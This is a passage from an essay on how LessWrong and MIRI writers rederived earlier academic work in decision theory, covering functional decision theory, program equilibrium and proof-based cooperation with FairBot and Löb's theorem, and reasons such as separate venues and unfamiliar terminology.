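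MacAskill preferred to use causal decision theory to evaluate acts and characters separately. Defecting may then be the right act even when being a cooperative person is best, because cooperative people get more chances to cooperate. Greene describes the same choice as one between two experiments on Newcomb's problem. The first compares acts while holding the prediction fixed, and taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. The second compares decision theories, as a pharmacist compares drugs, and people whose theory tells them to take one box end up richer. Greene, Gauthier and Yudkowsky all prefer the second experiment.

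### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

A shorter paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, fared better. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, presented it at a philosophy workshop in Seattle (Soares and Levinstein 2017). The *Journal of Philosophy* later published it with the order of the names reversed (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

Their main new example involves Death, who predicts perfectly where you will be tomorrow and goes there to collect you. You can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets a valuable conversation with the gods. The payoffs are:

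| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, Olympus is worse than either city, so a causal theorist never climbs it. But Death will be wherever she goes, so she gets 0. An FDT agent climbs and gets 500. Levinstein and Soares thought every standard version of causal decision theory failed here, though they noted Spohn's as a possible exception. Their best argument against causal decision theory may therefore not apply to Spohn's theory, the closest predecessor of their own.

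When MIRI announced the paper in *New paper* (2017), it reported that FDT did better than all earlier theories in every case. The last case in the journal manuscript is less favorable to FDT. You can shoot at a tyrant, which is worth 10 if you hit and −30 if you miss, or not shoot, which is worth 0. A fifth of the population have a lesion that makes them always miss and far more willing to shoot. On one way of filling in the details, an FDT agent shoots, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. But with the frequencies given, two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooters average about −17. Levinstein and Soares reply that shooters do worse only because of factors outside the theory's control, which is much like what causal theorists say about Newcomb's problem.

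The workshop version describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and names Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier as sources of related ideas. The manuscript still names the three philosophers but blanks out the forum references, presumably for anonymous review. It cites Gauthier's 1994 article but, like the longer paper, omits *Morals by Agreement* and Fisher. Levinstein and Soares also leave the theory of impossible suppositions to future work. Their paper was published despite both gaps, which supports Schwarz's view that the longer paper failed mostly because of its presentation.

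They do settle two of MacAskill's questions. They write that FDT is a theory of which act to perform, not which algorithm to have. An FDT agent also takes both boxes if the predictor bases its prediction only on eye colour.

### FDT in 2025 and 2026

The longer paper appears never to have been published in a journal. In January 2025, Wikipedia editors debated whether to delete the site's article on the theory, and one objected that an article can't rest entirely on preprints and blog posts (*Functional Decision Theory*, 2025). *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical essay from June 2026, estimates that at most a handful of academic decision theorists accept FDT.

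Researchers outside philosophy have returned to some of the same problems. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a general measure for comparing decision theories. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes measuring how well a population would do if education or policy made everyone follow a given theory. Under certain assumptions, Sjölander's own new theory performs best. In it, agents maximise what they believe their utility would be if they acted differently.

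Neal, a statistician, argues that causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem once you make the details concrete. In experiments that someone could run today, the predictor would rely on statistical patterns in people's backgrounds and examination results, and Neal thinks you should take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, and then you couldn't tell whether you were the real participant or the simulation. Your choice might therefore cause the million to go into the box, so a causal theorist should take only that box.

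Neal's answers are close to those an FDT agent would give. An FDT agent also takes both boxes when the predictor relies on something like eye colour, and one box when the predictor runs the agent's decision procedure. Neal reaches his answers without supposing anything impossible, but his argument for taking one box requires the simulation to be conscious, which the FDT agent's argument does not.

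## Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code

Yudkowsky and Soares asked readers to imagine a twin who reasons exactly as they do. A computer program can have such a twin, and can recognize it by reading its code. In the 1980s, two academics used this check to get cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. LessWrong members later rederived the result, discovered the academic versions in 2012, and cited them in a paper that extended the result.

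### A program that recognises itself

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a game in which two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The game is one-shot, meaning the players meet once and can't punish each other later. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating.

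Howard replaced the players with programs. Each program receives the other's source code and must then cooperate or defect. A program could decide by running its opponent's code, but if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches an answer.

Howard's program, MIRROR, instead compares the text of the opponent's code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect enter a tournament in which every program plays every other once. Each MIRROR scores 2 points against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each defector, for a total of 13. Each defector scores 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9.

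A program can't recognise itself by containing a copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain a copy too, and so on for ever. Howard got around this with a trick programmers call quining. His program is a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's code has exactly this form. Howard's appendix gives the program in 37 lines of BASIC.

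Howard credited Ken Binmore with the idea of studying players who can read each other's programs. Just before the article went to press, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had independently proved the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, and he added a note saying so.

Tennenholtz (2004) gave the idea its usual name in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player would do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of a program like MIRROR form a program equilibrium because each defects against any other program, so a player who submits something else gets at most 1 point instead of 2.

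Tennenholtz also proved a more general theorem. With any number of players, programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives every player at least their threat point, which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold them. In Howard's game, each player's threat point is 1. One player could therefore always cooperate while the other cooperates three-quarters of the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. Both submit the same program, which plays each player's agreed strategy and defects if the other program's text differs. The theorem allows lopsided bargains as well as fair ones, and doesn't predict which one the players will reach.

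Tennenholtz mentioned Howard only in passing, referring to conditional moves "as discussed by e.g. Howard and Danielson" and citing an encyclopedia in a footnote. The mention doesn't show whether he knew that Howard had published the same program sixteen years earlier.

### One changed character

Howard saw the weakness himself. If someone copies MIRROR but adds a space to one line, the new version cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. Andrew Critch made the same point in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) using the example of a changed comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. If two programmers who wanted to cooperate each wrote their own version of MIRROR, their programs would almost certainly defect against each other.

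Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma, so that the rest of the code could differ. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000), Nakayama went further with a program that cooperates with all its "kin", where kinship can be any relation between programs that a computer can check. But Nakayama also proved that no such program can work out, for every opponent, whether that opponent is another kinship-recognising program with the same definition of kin.

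These repairs still require someone to decide in advance which differences between programs don't matter. Howard described cooperating with a wider range of opponents without becoming open to exploitation as "a genuine problem".

### What the forum writers knew

Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, first took up the game in *Reformalizing PD*, citing no academic work. His program begins with a fixed block of code and cooperates with any opponent that begins with the same block. The code after the block can deal with other opponents in any way. This is close to Howard's suggestion about subroutines. Vladimir Nesov objected that the program would reject an equivalent one with an extra comment in the block, which is Howard's problem with the extra spaces. Slepnev answered that programmers could all settle on the shortest or alphabetically first block that works.

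In 2010 Slepnev found a better answer, which he described in *AI cooperation in practice*. Two programs each search for a proof that both will give the same output, and cooperate if they find one. He credited Yudkowsky with the informal version of this strategy. Slepnev wanted it to work even between a human-made AI and an alien one with completely different code. He thought he could prove that the two programs would cooperate, but warned that he had studied the relevant logic for only four days.

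Slepnev was still unaware of the earlier papers in May 2012, when he posted part of a draft for an academic article as *Loebian cooperation version 2*. Its Theorem 1 is the same result that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz had already published, but the post mentions none of them. A reader suggested that the theorem was a special case of one about guaranteed minimum payoffs. Slepnev replied that he had proved something like that too and called it "freaky fairness". Another LessWrong user had shown that Slepnev's more general result failed for more than two players, a restriction that Tennenholtz's theorem does not have.

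Later that year, Slepnev was looking for papers about decisions with limited computing time and found a 2009 article on program equilibria by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. He wrote in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”* that the discovery had given him "a mini-crisis of faith" and a new appreciation of academia. He and the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire had both searched the literature before without finding these papers. As far as he knew, academics had not discovered cooperation by proof, but he added that he might easily be wrong about that too.

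Slepnev's discovery changed how the group presented its work. LaVictoire's *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) announced a paper of the same name, which six people had begun at a MIRI workshop that April. LaVictoire listed the self-recognising program under "Previously known", dated it to the 1980s at the latest, and credited Slepnev's 2010 post with the proof-based program. The paper (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) cites Binmore, McAfee, Howard, Tennenholtz and Fortnow, but not Nakayama's paper. It renames MIRROR "CliqueBot" but states where the program came from.

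### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues call the proof-based program FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof must be in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules that lets a computer check every step. The paper uses Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express claims about programs because numbers can encode programs and proofs.

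If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. How two FairBots will treat each other is less obvious. They might both find proofs and cooperate, or both find no proof and defect, and either outcome seems to fit their code.

The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is that, for any statement X, if the system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X itself.

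Suppose Ann and Ben each write a FairBot, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that Ann's program cooperates with Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's cooperates with Ann's.

1. Ben's program cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true.
2. Ann's program cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if B is provable, A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" gives you a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" is provable, then by steps 1 and 2 "A and B" is true.
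4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the two programs' code and some elementary logic, so the system can prove the conclusion of step 3.
5. That conclusion has the form Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as X. So the system can prove "A and B".
6. Proofs of A and B therefore exist. Each program finds the one it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The cooperation result follows almost entirely from Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. The theorem assumes that the system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true". Quining makes it possible to write a statement S that means "if S is provable, then X is true". Suppose S is provable. The system can check the proof of S, so it can also prove that S is provable, and from these two facts it can prove X. By the theorem's assumption, X is then true. This shows that if S is provable, X is true, which is the statement S. So we have proved S, and because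 S is provable, X follows. The system can go through this whole argument itself, so it proves X.

No similar argument makes the two programs defect. FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. To prove that no such proof exists, the proof system would have to prove that it contains no contradictions, because a contradictory system can prove anything. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

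Slepnev's condition for cooperating confused several of his readers in 2010. One asked what his program would do against a "Defection Rock" that always defects. If the program defects too, the outputs match, which seems to meet its condition for cooperating. Slepnev answered that it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the outputs match. If it found one and cooperated, the outputs would differ and the proof would be wrong, so it finds no proof and defects. The program can't use this reasoning itself, because it can't prove that its own proofs are reliable. A later forum post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, argues that Slepnev's condition and the one in the 2014 paper are logically equivalent.

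FairBot solves the problem Howard posed in 1988. Ann's and Ben's programs can have different code and even use different formal systems, and neither can be exploited if its system is sound. Barasz and colleagues took the game, the use of quining and the concept of program equilibrium from earlier work, but proof-based cooperation was new. The closest academic attempt they cite, by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, looks for pairs of actions that are consistent with both programs' statements about each other. Many games have several such pairs, or none, so the method doesn't always give an answer.

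### PrudentBot and its limits

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, though FairBot would score one more point by defecting. Barasz and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and put you in hospital but almost certainly won't. You wouldn't infect your friends in return for not being hospitalized.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. To prove the second condition, PrudentBot may also assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption when it faces FairBot, which defects against DefectBot only if Peano Arithmetic does not prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

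| | Against its own copy | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | CliqueBot defects and gets 3 | Both defect |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | PrudentBot defects and gets 3 | Both defect |

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes that particular program. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. They point out that the economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning had found similar obstacles in the early 1990s.

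They also admit that the set-up is artificial, since it needs a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly an enormous amount of computing. In 2010 Slepnev guessed that his programs would need a proof about 10,000 symbols long. A reader estimated that a computer the size of the universe could check every proof only up to a length of about 500 symbols. Slepnev replied that the programs could try cleverer searches first.

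### Later academic work

The proofs in the 2014 paper concern formulas of arithmetic that can use proofs of any length. Barasz and colleagues said that the results would carry over to real programs, which have to stop searching at some point, but didn't work out the details. Critch worked them out in his 2016 paper. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which implies that two FairBots that each search proofs up to length k will cooperate if k is large enough, although one might expect them to run out of proofs and defect. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of the paper in 2019, with "open-source game theory" in the title.

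Critch and his colleagues later argued that this kind of result has to come before the study of equilibrium. Economists who say that programmers are in equilibrium assume that each programmer can predict what the programs will do when they meet, but a programmer who relied on intuition could easily get this wrong with FairBot.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) introduced a way for programs to cooperate without proofs. The article starts from the fragility of Tennenholtz's program and appeared in *Theory and Decision*, which had published Howard's article thirty years earlier. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and ends the chain. The others copy it, so both players cooperate.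 If ε is 5 percent, the chain has 20 links on average.

One can check with Howard's payoffs that nobody gains by submitting something else. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The opponent's expected payoff is then

1 − q + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

The opponent's payoff rises with q as long as ε is below one half, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. However, a program that always defects can exploit Oesterheld's program 5 percent of the time, whereas it can never exploit FairBot.

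Much of this idea appeared on the forum first. In *Reformalizing PD*, Slepnev proposed a second game in which programs can simulate each other but not read each other's code, and gave them random numbers so they could break out of endless simulations. During LessWrong's 2013 tournament for programs that read each other's code, a participant posted the same rule as Oesterheld's, called it MimicBot, and asked whether there was any literature on it.

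In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that his program and the proof-based FairBots cooperate with each other. The argument again uses Löb's theorem. If FairBot can prove that Oesterheld's program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and Oesterheld's program then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates if its cooperation is provable, and by Löb's theorem it follows that its cooperation is provable.

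Few tournament entrants have used anything so elaborate. LessWrong's tournament drew 21 entries, and the top three all ignored their opponents' code and acted at random, with the winner more likely to defect than to cooperate. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled a later tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for a string that on its own would mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan thought this made little sense on reflection, but might be better than nothing for a program with little time to analyse its opponent.

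These results are consistent with the theory, because cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which builds on Tennenholtz's definitions, proves that any pair of fixed actions that is an equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when programs play it. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium, since neither can do better by responding to the code of a program that will defect anyway.

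### Language models and learning agents

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers have begun to use them as players. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses Tennenholtz's set-up, in which each player submits a program that receives the opponent's source code and returns an action. In its prisoner's dilemma, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gains a player two extra points, compared with only one in Howard's game.

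FairBot also appears in machine learning papers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) is about agents that choose their behaviour in response to one another's policies. An appendix uses Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate, and sets out to prove that they form an equilibrium.

Most AI systems today are neural networks, which consist of numbers instead of readable instructions. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, adapted program equilibrium to this case. Each player chooses a list of numbers, and a fixed rule turns both lists into each player's probability of cooperating. Each player then keeps adjusting its numbers in the direction that raises its own payoff. Todorov and colleagues calculated how strongly the players must respond to each other's numbers before this learning leads towards cooperation instead of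 defection.

The threshold follows from Howard's payoffs. If you cooperate with probability x and your opponent with probability y, you expect 1 − x + 2y points. Suppose a change to your numbers raises x by 1 percentage point and, because your opponent's behaviour depends on your numbers, raises y by s percentage points. You lose 0.01 points through your own cooperation and gain 0.02 × s through your opponent's, so the change raises your expected score if s is more than one half. An identical copy that always changed as you did would have an s of 1, and an opponent that ignored your numbers would have an s of 0. MIRROR allows no values in between, since it treats an opponent that differs by one space the same as an unrelated program.

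Reading code is only one way to make cooperation in selfish agents' interest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* studies several for language-model agents, including contracts under which agents pay each other depending on what they do. It combines existing proof ideas for each mechanism into a single theorem that these mechanisms can achieve any outcome every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. Tennenholtz's theorem covers more outcomes because it requires only that each player get at least their threat point, but the players must be able to read one another's programs.

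## Why the earlier work was missed

In each of the six cases, an academic had worked out the central idea, or something close to it, at least nineteen years before a forum writer did. But not all of the forum writers overlooked this work.

| Forum term | Academic term | Earliest forum-side source | Earliest academic source | Kind of overlap | Did the authors know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems | Representation theorems, Dutch books, money pumps | Omohundro, 2007 | Ramsey, 1926 | Restatement | Yes |
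| Subagents, weak utility | Multi-utility representation, Richter-Peleg utility | Wentworth, 2019 | Aumann, 1962 | Mostly rederivation | Apparently not |
| Thornley's policy, Caprice Rule | Conservative Approach | Thornley, 2023 | Rabinowicz, 1995 | Probably rederivation | He knew the book that describes it, but may not have seen the connection |
| Updatelessness | Resolute choice, cohesive decision theory | Nesov and Dai, 2009 | McClennen, 1990 | Rederivation, though updateless decision theory as a whole is a recombination | Dai soon cited the economists, but apparently did not have McClennen in mind |
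| Timeless and functional decision theory | Constrained maximisation, disposition-based theory, Spohn's causal theory | Yudkowsky, 2010 | Gauthier, 1986 | Part rederivation, part new | Fisher, apparently yes; Spohn, probably not at first |
| CliqueBot, FairBot | Program equilibrium | Slepnev, by 2010 | McAfee, 1984 | Rederivation, except that cooperation by proof was new | Not until 2012 |

Omohundro and Yudkowsky knew of the theorems behind the coherence argument and named some of them, but they left out a condition when restating the results. A careful referee might have caught the omission, but a better literature search would not have helped.

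For the other five cases, the best evidence about what went wrong comes from the authors. Slepnev and Dai have said a fair amount about it, and Wentworth a little. Most other explanations come from people describing AI safety research in general, often with machine learning in mind. These explanations are plausible, but each fits some of the cases much better than others.

### Separate venues

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge research. A philosopher who submits a paper on sticking to plans can expect a referee to ask about McClennen. Schwarz similarly asked about Gauthier and Fisher when he refereed the paper on functional decision theory (FDT). A forum writer gets comments instead of referee reports, often from people who have read the same things as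 the writer.

In 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* described how researchers worried about existential risk from AI had built their own system for training, funding and publishing outside universities. (Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds much of this research.) One reason they worked outside universities was speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere.

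David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had urged safety researchers outside academia to publish in machine learning venues. According to Transformer, he reported in 2023 that they tended to give three reasons for not doing so:

- Everyone they want to talk to is already working with them.
- They don't know how to write machine learning papers.
- They are too busy with other things, and nobody wants to do it.

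The remark about already working with everyone they want to talk to matters most here, because someone who writes only for colleagues will hear about the precedents those colleagues know. Krueger's account is a stylised retelling of a few conversations, so it can't show how common these reasons are.

Krueger also speculated that avoiding publication protects researchers from competitors who might do the work better. Another forum member thought it more likely that people exaggerate the drawbacks of academic publishing because they find it boring. Both are guesses about motives. A commenter who writes for both journals and forums made a point more relevant to the present cases: it is easy to believe you are making progress on something that a referee would immediately recognise as a repeat.

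Wentworth may have missed the earlier work because he published outside economics journals. An economics journal would probably have sent his conjecture about committees to a reviewer who already knew the paper that proves much of it.

The other cases fit less well. Slepnev was drafting an academic article, so he was not avoiding journals. Thornley was an academic philosopher who knew Gustafsson's book. Speed is also a weak explanation for anything that happened in 2009, when nobody working on Newcomb's problem had to finish before the next model release.

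In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to group 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints by the content of their titles and abstracts. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work as preprints. The group closest to decision theory, which they labelled "alignment foundations", contained 988 items. Its five most prolific authors, including Demski and Wentworth, had 444 items between them, which is about 45 percent of the group, or less if they wrote some of these together. When a few people write so much of a subject, gaps in their reading can affect all of it.

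A similar divide exists between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two groups. But the study did not examine the divide between LessWrong and decision theorists, and it excluded work that had not appeared at a conference.

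Other surveys also omit the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed research, though it describes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as central platforms for certain communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, excluded blog posts because these usually lack useful metadata. They warn that communities working in parallel can "rediscover" each other's concepts without citing them, but they do not count examples. None of these studies measures how often forum posts on decision theory cite journals.

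According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), an ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and noted a risk that everyone in it would come to think alike. That makes it more plausible that a gap in one person's reading would spread to others, but it does not show that this happened in any of the six cases.

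### Names that defeat a search

The best-documented failed searches are Slepnev's and LaVictoire's for earlier work on program equilibrium. The titles probably made that work harder to find. Someone who had never seen the phrase "program equilibrium" would be unlikely to guess it, and Howard's title, "Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", could describe many papers. The failed searches are documented, but this explanation for them is only an inference.

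In another example, a search for theorems about representative agents found little of use, although the theorems existed. Similarly, a reader who looked up "conservation of expected evidence" found only Yudkowsky's post.

Different vocabulary may also have kept Dai from finding McClennen's work. "Updateless" means that an algorithm doesn't update its probabilities, while "resolute" describes a person's character. Someone who had read both could see the resemblance, but neither word would lead a reader to the other. A programmer who thinks of an agent as a function with inputs and outputs also has little reason to look up "dynamic choice", the heading under which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses resoluteness.

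Academics had not agreed on a name either. McClennen wrote about resolute choice, Meacham about cohesive decision theory and Gustafsson about the Conservative Approach. These ideas differ in detail, so the separate names are reasonable. But a search for one would not necessarily have turned up the others.

Different words can't explain every case. Wentworth shared the phrase "incomplete preferences" with the economists, and Thornley used the standard philosophical vocabulary throughout.

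New names have advantages for the people who use them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites Ahmed and colleagues as counting shared jargon among the sources of the AI safety community's influence. But shared jargon can also confuse insiders. A forum index of safety projects says, as a complaint, that researchers lack common knowledge of which ideas others have abandoned and which they have merely renamed.

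### Low opinions of philosophy

Dai has blamed Yudkowsky's early influence for some of the field's beliefs. One is that academic philosophers aren't very good at their jobs, and that alignment researchers can solve the necessary philosophical problems themselves while building safe AI. Another is that decision theory is the most important of those problems. People who held these beliefs had a reason to work on decision theory but little reason to read the academic literature on it.

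Dai says he argued against these beliefs to some extent, but perhaps not hard enough, because he benefited from them. He was already interested in decision theory and had found a community that thought it was important and took his ideas seriously.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, disagreed with part of Dai's account. She thought academic philosophers had historically lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now provides, and were not unusually bad at their jobs. Her view, like Dai's, could lead people to read less of the earlier work, because there is less reason to study old attempts if the tools behind them could not solve the problem.

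Yudkowsky was blunter in a 2011 argument with Muehlhauser. He described philosophy as a sick field whose members argue instead of testing their ideas, and thought novices should stay away from it. Muehlhauser replied with a list of more than twenty useful contributions from mainstream philosophy, noting that some of this work followed Yudkowsky's own recommendations and that Yudkowsky had used some of it. He also argued that many of LessWrong's standard positions had been standard for half a century among philosophers who followed W. V. Quine in treating philosophy as continuous with science.

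Muehlhauser defended only part of philosophy. He titled another 2011 post "Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline", and suspected that he agreed with Yudkowsky about mainstream philosophy more than most LessWrong readers did. He also noted that readers had strongly upvoted his defence of philosophy and his list of its contributions, whereas an earlier post by Yudkowsky against philosophy had been controversial. The low opinion of philosophy was therefore influential on the forum but far from universal.

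Muehlhauser also complained that year that he saw surprisingly little interest on LessWrong in the academic literature on some of the forum's main topics, even though Yudkowsky had named scholarship as one of his twelve virtues of rationality. He advised anyone tackling a serious question outside their expertise to look for existing work to build on, starting with the Wikipedia article and its references. He still thought LessWrong was better at scholarship than most communities.

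In a follow-up, Muehlhauser distinguished studying a literature from citing it. He thought that if you have read the earlier work and decided that nobody had the right approach, citing it mostly signals that you know it. But citations also help readers find earlier work. Although Yudkowsky apparently knew of Fisher's theory, readers would not have learned of it from the 2017 paper on FDT.

Disdain for philosophers does little to explain why the precedents for the programs and the committees were missed, since those came from economics and computer science. Slepnev had also looked for earlier work. Dai's post on the absent-minded driver shows that he did not simply dismiss the professionals either. Disdain better explains why Yudkowsky would have missed Spohn's work, but Muehlhauser was guessing when he said that Yudkowsky had not known of it.

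Dai has also given a more specific reason why people worked from scratch. By his account, Yudkowsky withheld timeless decision theory to test other people's ability to do this kind of research. He hinted that it involved Newcomb's problem and cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and assigned people at the Singularity Institute to reconstruct it. None of them got very close before Dai posted updateless decision theory (UDT).

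Spohn's paper would have been a useful clue, but people given a puzzle tend to work on it before checking whether someone has published the answer. This account relies only on Dai's recollection, though he was one of the people following the hints.

### Different questions

Thornley's three questions are what is rational, what we should build and what agents will do. They can have different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts.

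Suppose Newcomb's predictor will read a program's code before filling the boxes. A causal decision theorist should write the program to take one box, because this causes the predictor to put in the million. But she will tell a person already standing in front of the boxes to take both. Paul Christiano, who helped write the paper on FairBot, has said he hopes nobody thinks we should build an AI that uses causal decision theory. He added that causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend building one, because doing so has bad consequences.

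In a 2018 interview with the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a causal decision theorist, distinguished committing to a decision theory from acting on it later. She thought AI researchers could get this kind of insight from decision theory.

Each side found the other's work less interesting than it expected, perhaps because they were asking different questions. The forum asked what to build, which looks to a causal decision theorist like a straightforward application of her own theory. Someone who wants to build a machine may see little use in a long debate about whether resoluteness is rational.

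Differences in purpose help explain why the earlier work was missed. Thornley was assessing a forecast, while Gustafsson was judging rationality, and the economists had proved their theorems about groups for their own purposes.

Different purposes do not explain why Slepnev missed Howard's article, because both men were asking how programs that read each other's code could cooperate. For updatelessness, different purposes explain at most part of why the earlier work was missed, because Dai also cared about what is rational and later resisted a proposal to give up that question.

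### What academics had to read

The simplest reason academics also overlooked forum work is that much of it was not in a form they were used to evaluating. In the same interview, when Greaves was asked about alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory, she first mentioned a theory by the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood and a paper by Frank Arntzenius, so she was open to new ideas. Then she turned to functional, timeless and updateless decision theory.

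Greaves found it much less clear what these theories were. She told 80,000 Hours that nobody had written them up with "the level of precision and rigor" that philosophers bring to the causal and evidential theories. She could not tell whether any of them was a real competitor or whether they were "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one.

Her complaint was fair about UDT, which had no academic paper nine years after Dai's post. It was less fair about FDT, because Yudkowsky and Soares had put a formal definition online in 2017, although they still lacked an account of impossible suppositions.

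Dai has largely accepted that UDT was missed partly because it had no academic paper, one of the few causes that an author has confirmed. He says that neither he nor anyone else has found a rigorous version of UDT without serious open problems, that he dislikes writing academic papers, and that FDT seemed close enough once it had been published. He still doubted that the lack of a paper should have mattered so much to academics who could have read the posts.

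Greaves said in the interview that her institute existed partly to bring academic rigour to ideas from blog posts by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. This rigour might mean spending a year perfecting a single footnote. Thornley later worked at the institute.

Journals were also slow. Meacham submitted his article on cohesive decision theory in 2008, the year before Dai's post, but it was not published until 2010. *Cheating Death in Damascus* took three years to get from a workshop to a journal. Such delays can explain why people working on the same idea at the same time missed each other's work, but not why McClennen's book was missed, since it had been out for nineteen years when Dai wrote his post.

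Academics also doubted the subject. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how you might feel about someone trying to recruit you to their religion.

Decision theory contributed to that reputation. Transformer cites as examples of unsubstantiated claims on LessWrong the ideas that AIs will be rational agents and that they might base decisions on what other imagined AIs might do. The first is the conclusion of the coherence argument, and the second resembles FDT's account of cooperation with distant copies. According to Krueger, claims like these convinced some established researchers that people on the forum were very confident and knew very little. Academics who had formed that opinion were unlikely to look for new theories there.

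Dai suspects that academic philosophers are also less interested in AI, and so give more weight to what seems rational for a human. If so, that would help explain why AI safety writers see paying Omega as sensible design while academic philosophers see it as a mistake.

### Multiple discovery and unconnected literatures

In the early 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent rediscovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries apparently made only once are the ones that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries in detail. Merton also noticed that others had repeatedly proposed this theory before him, so it was itself an example of rediscovery.

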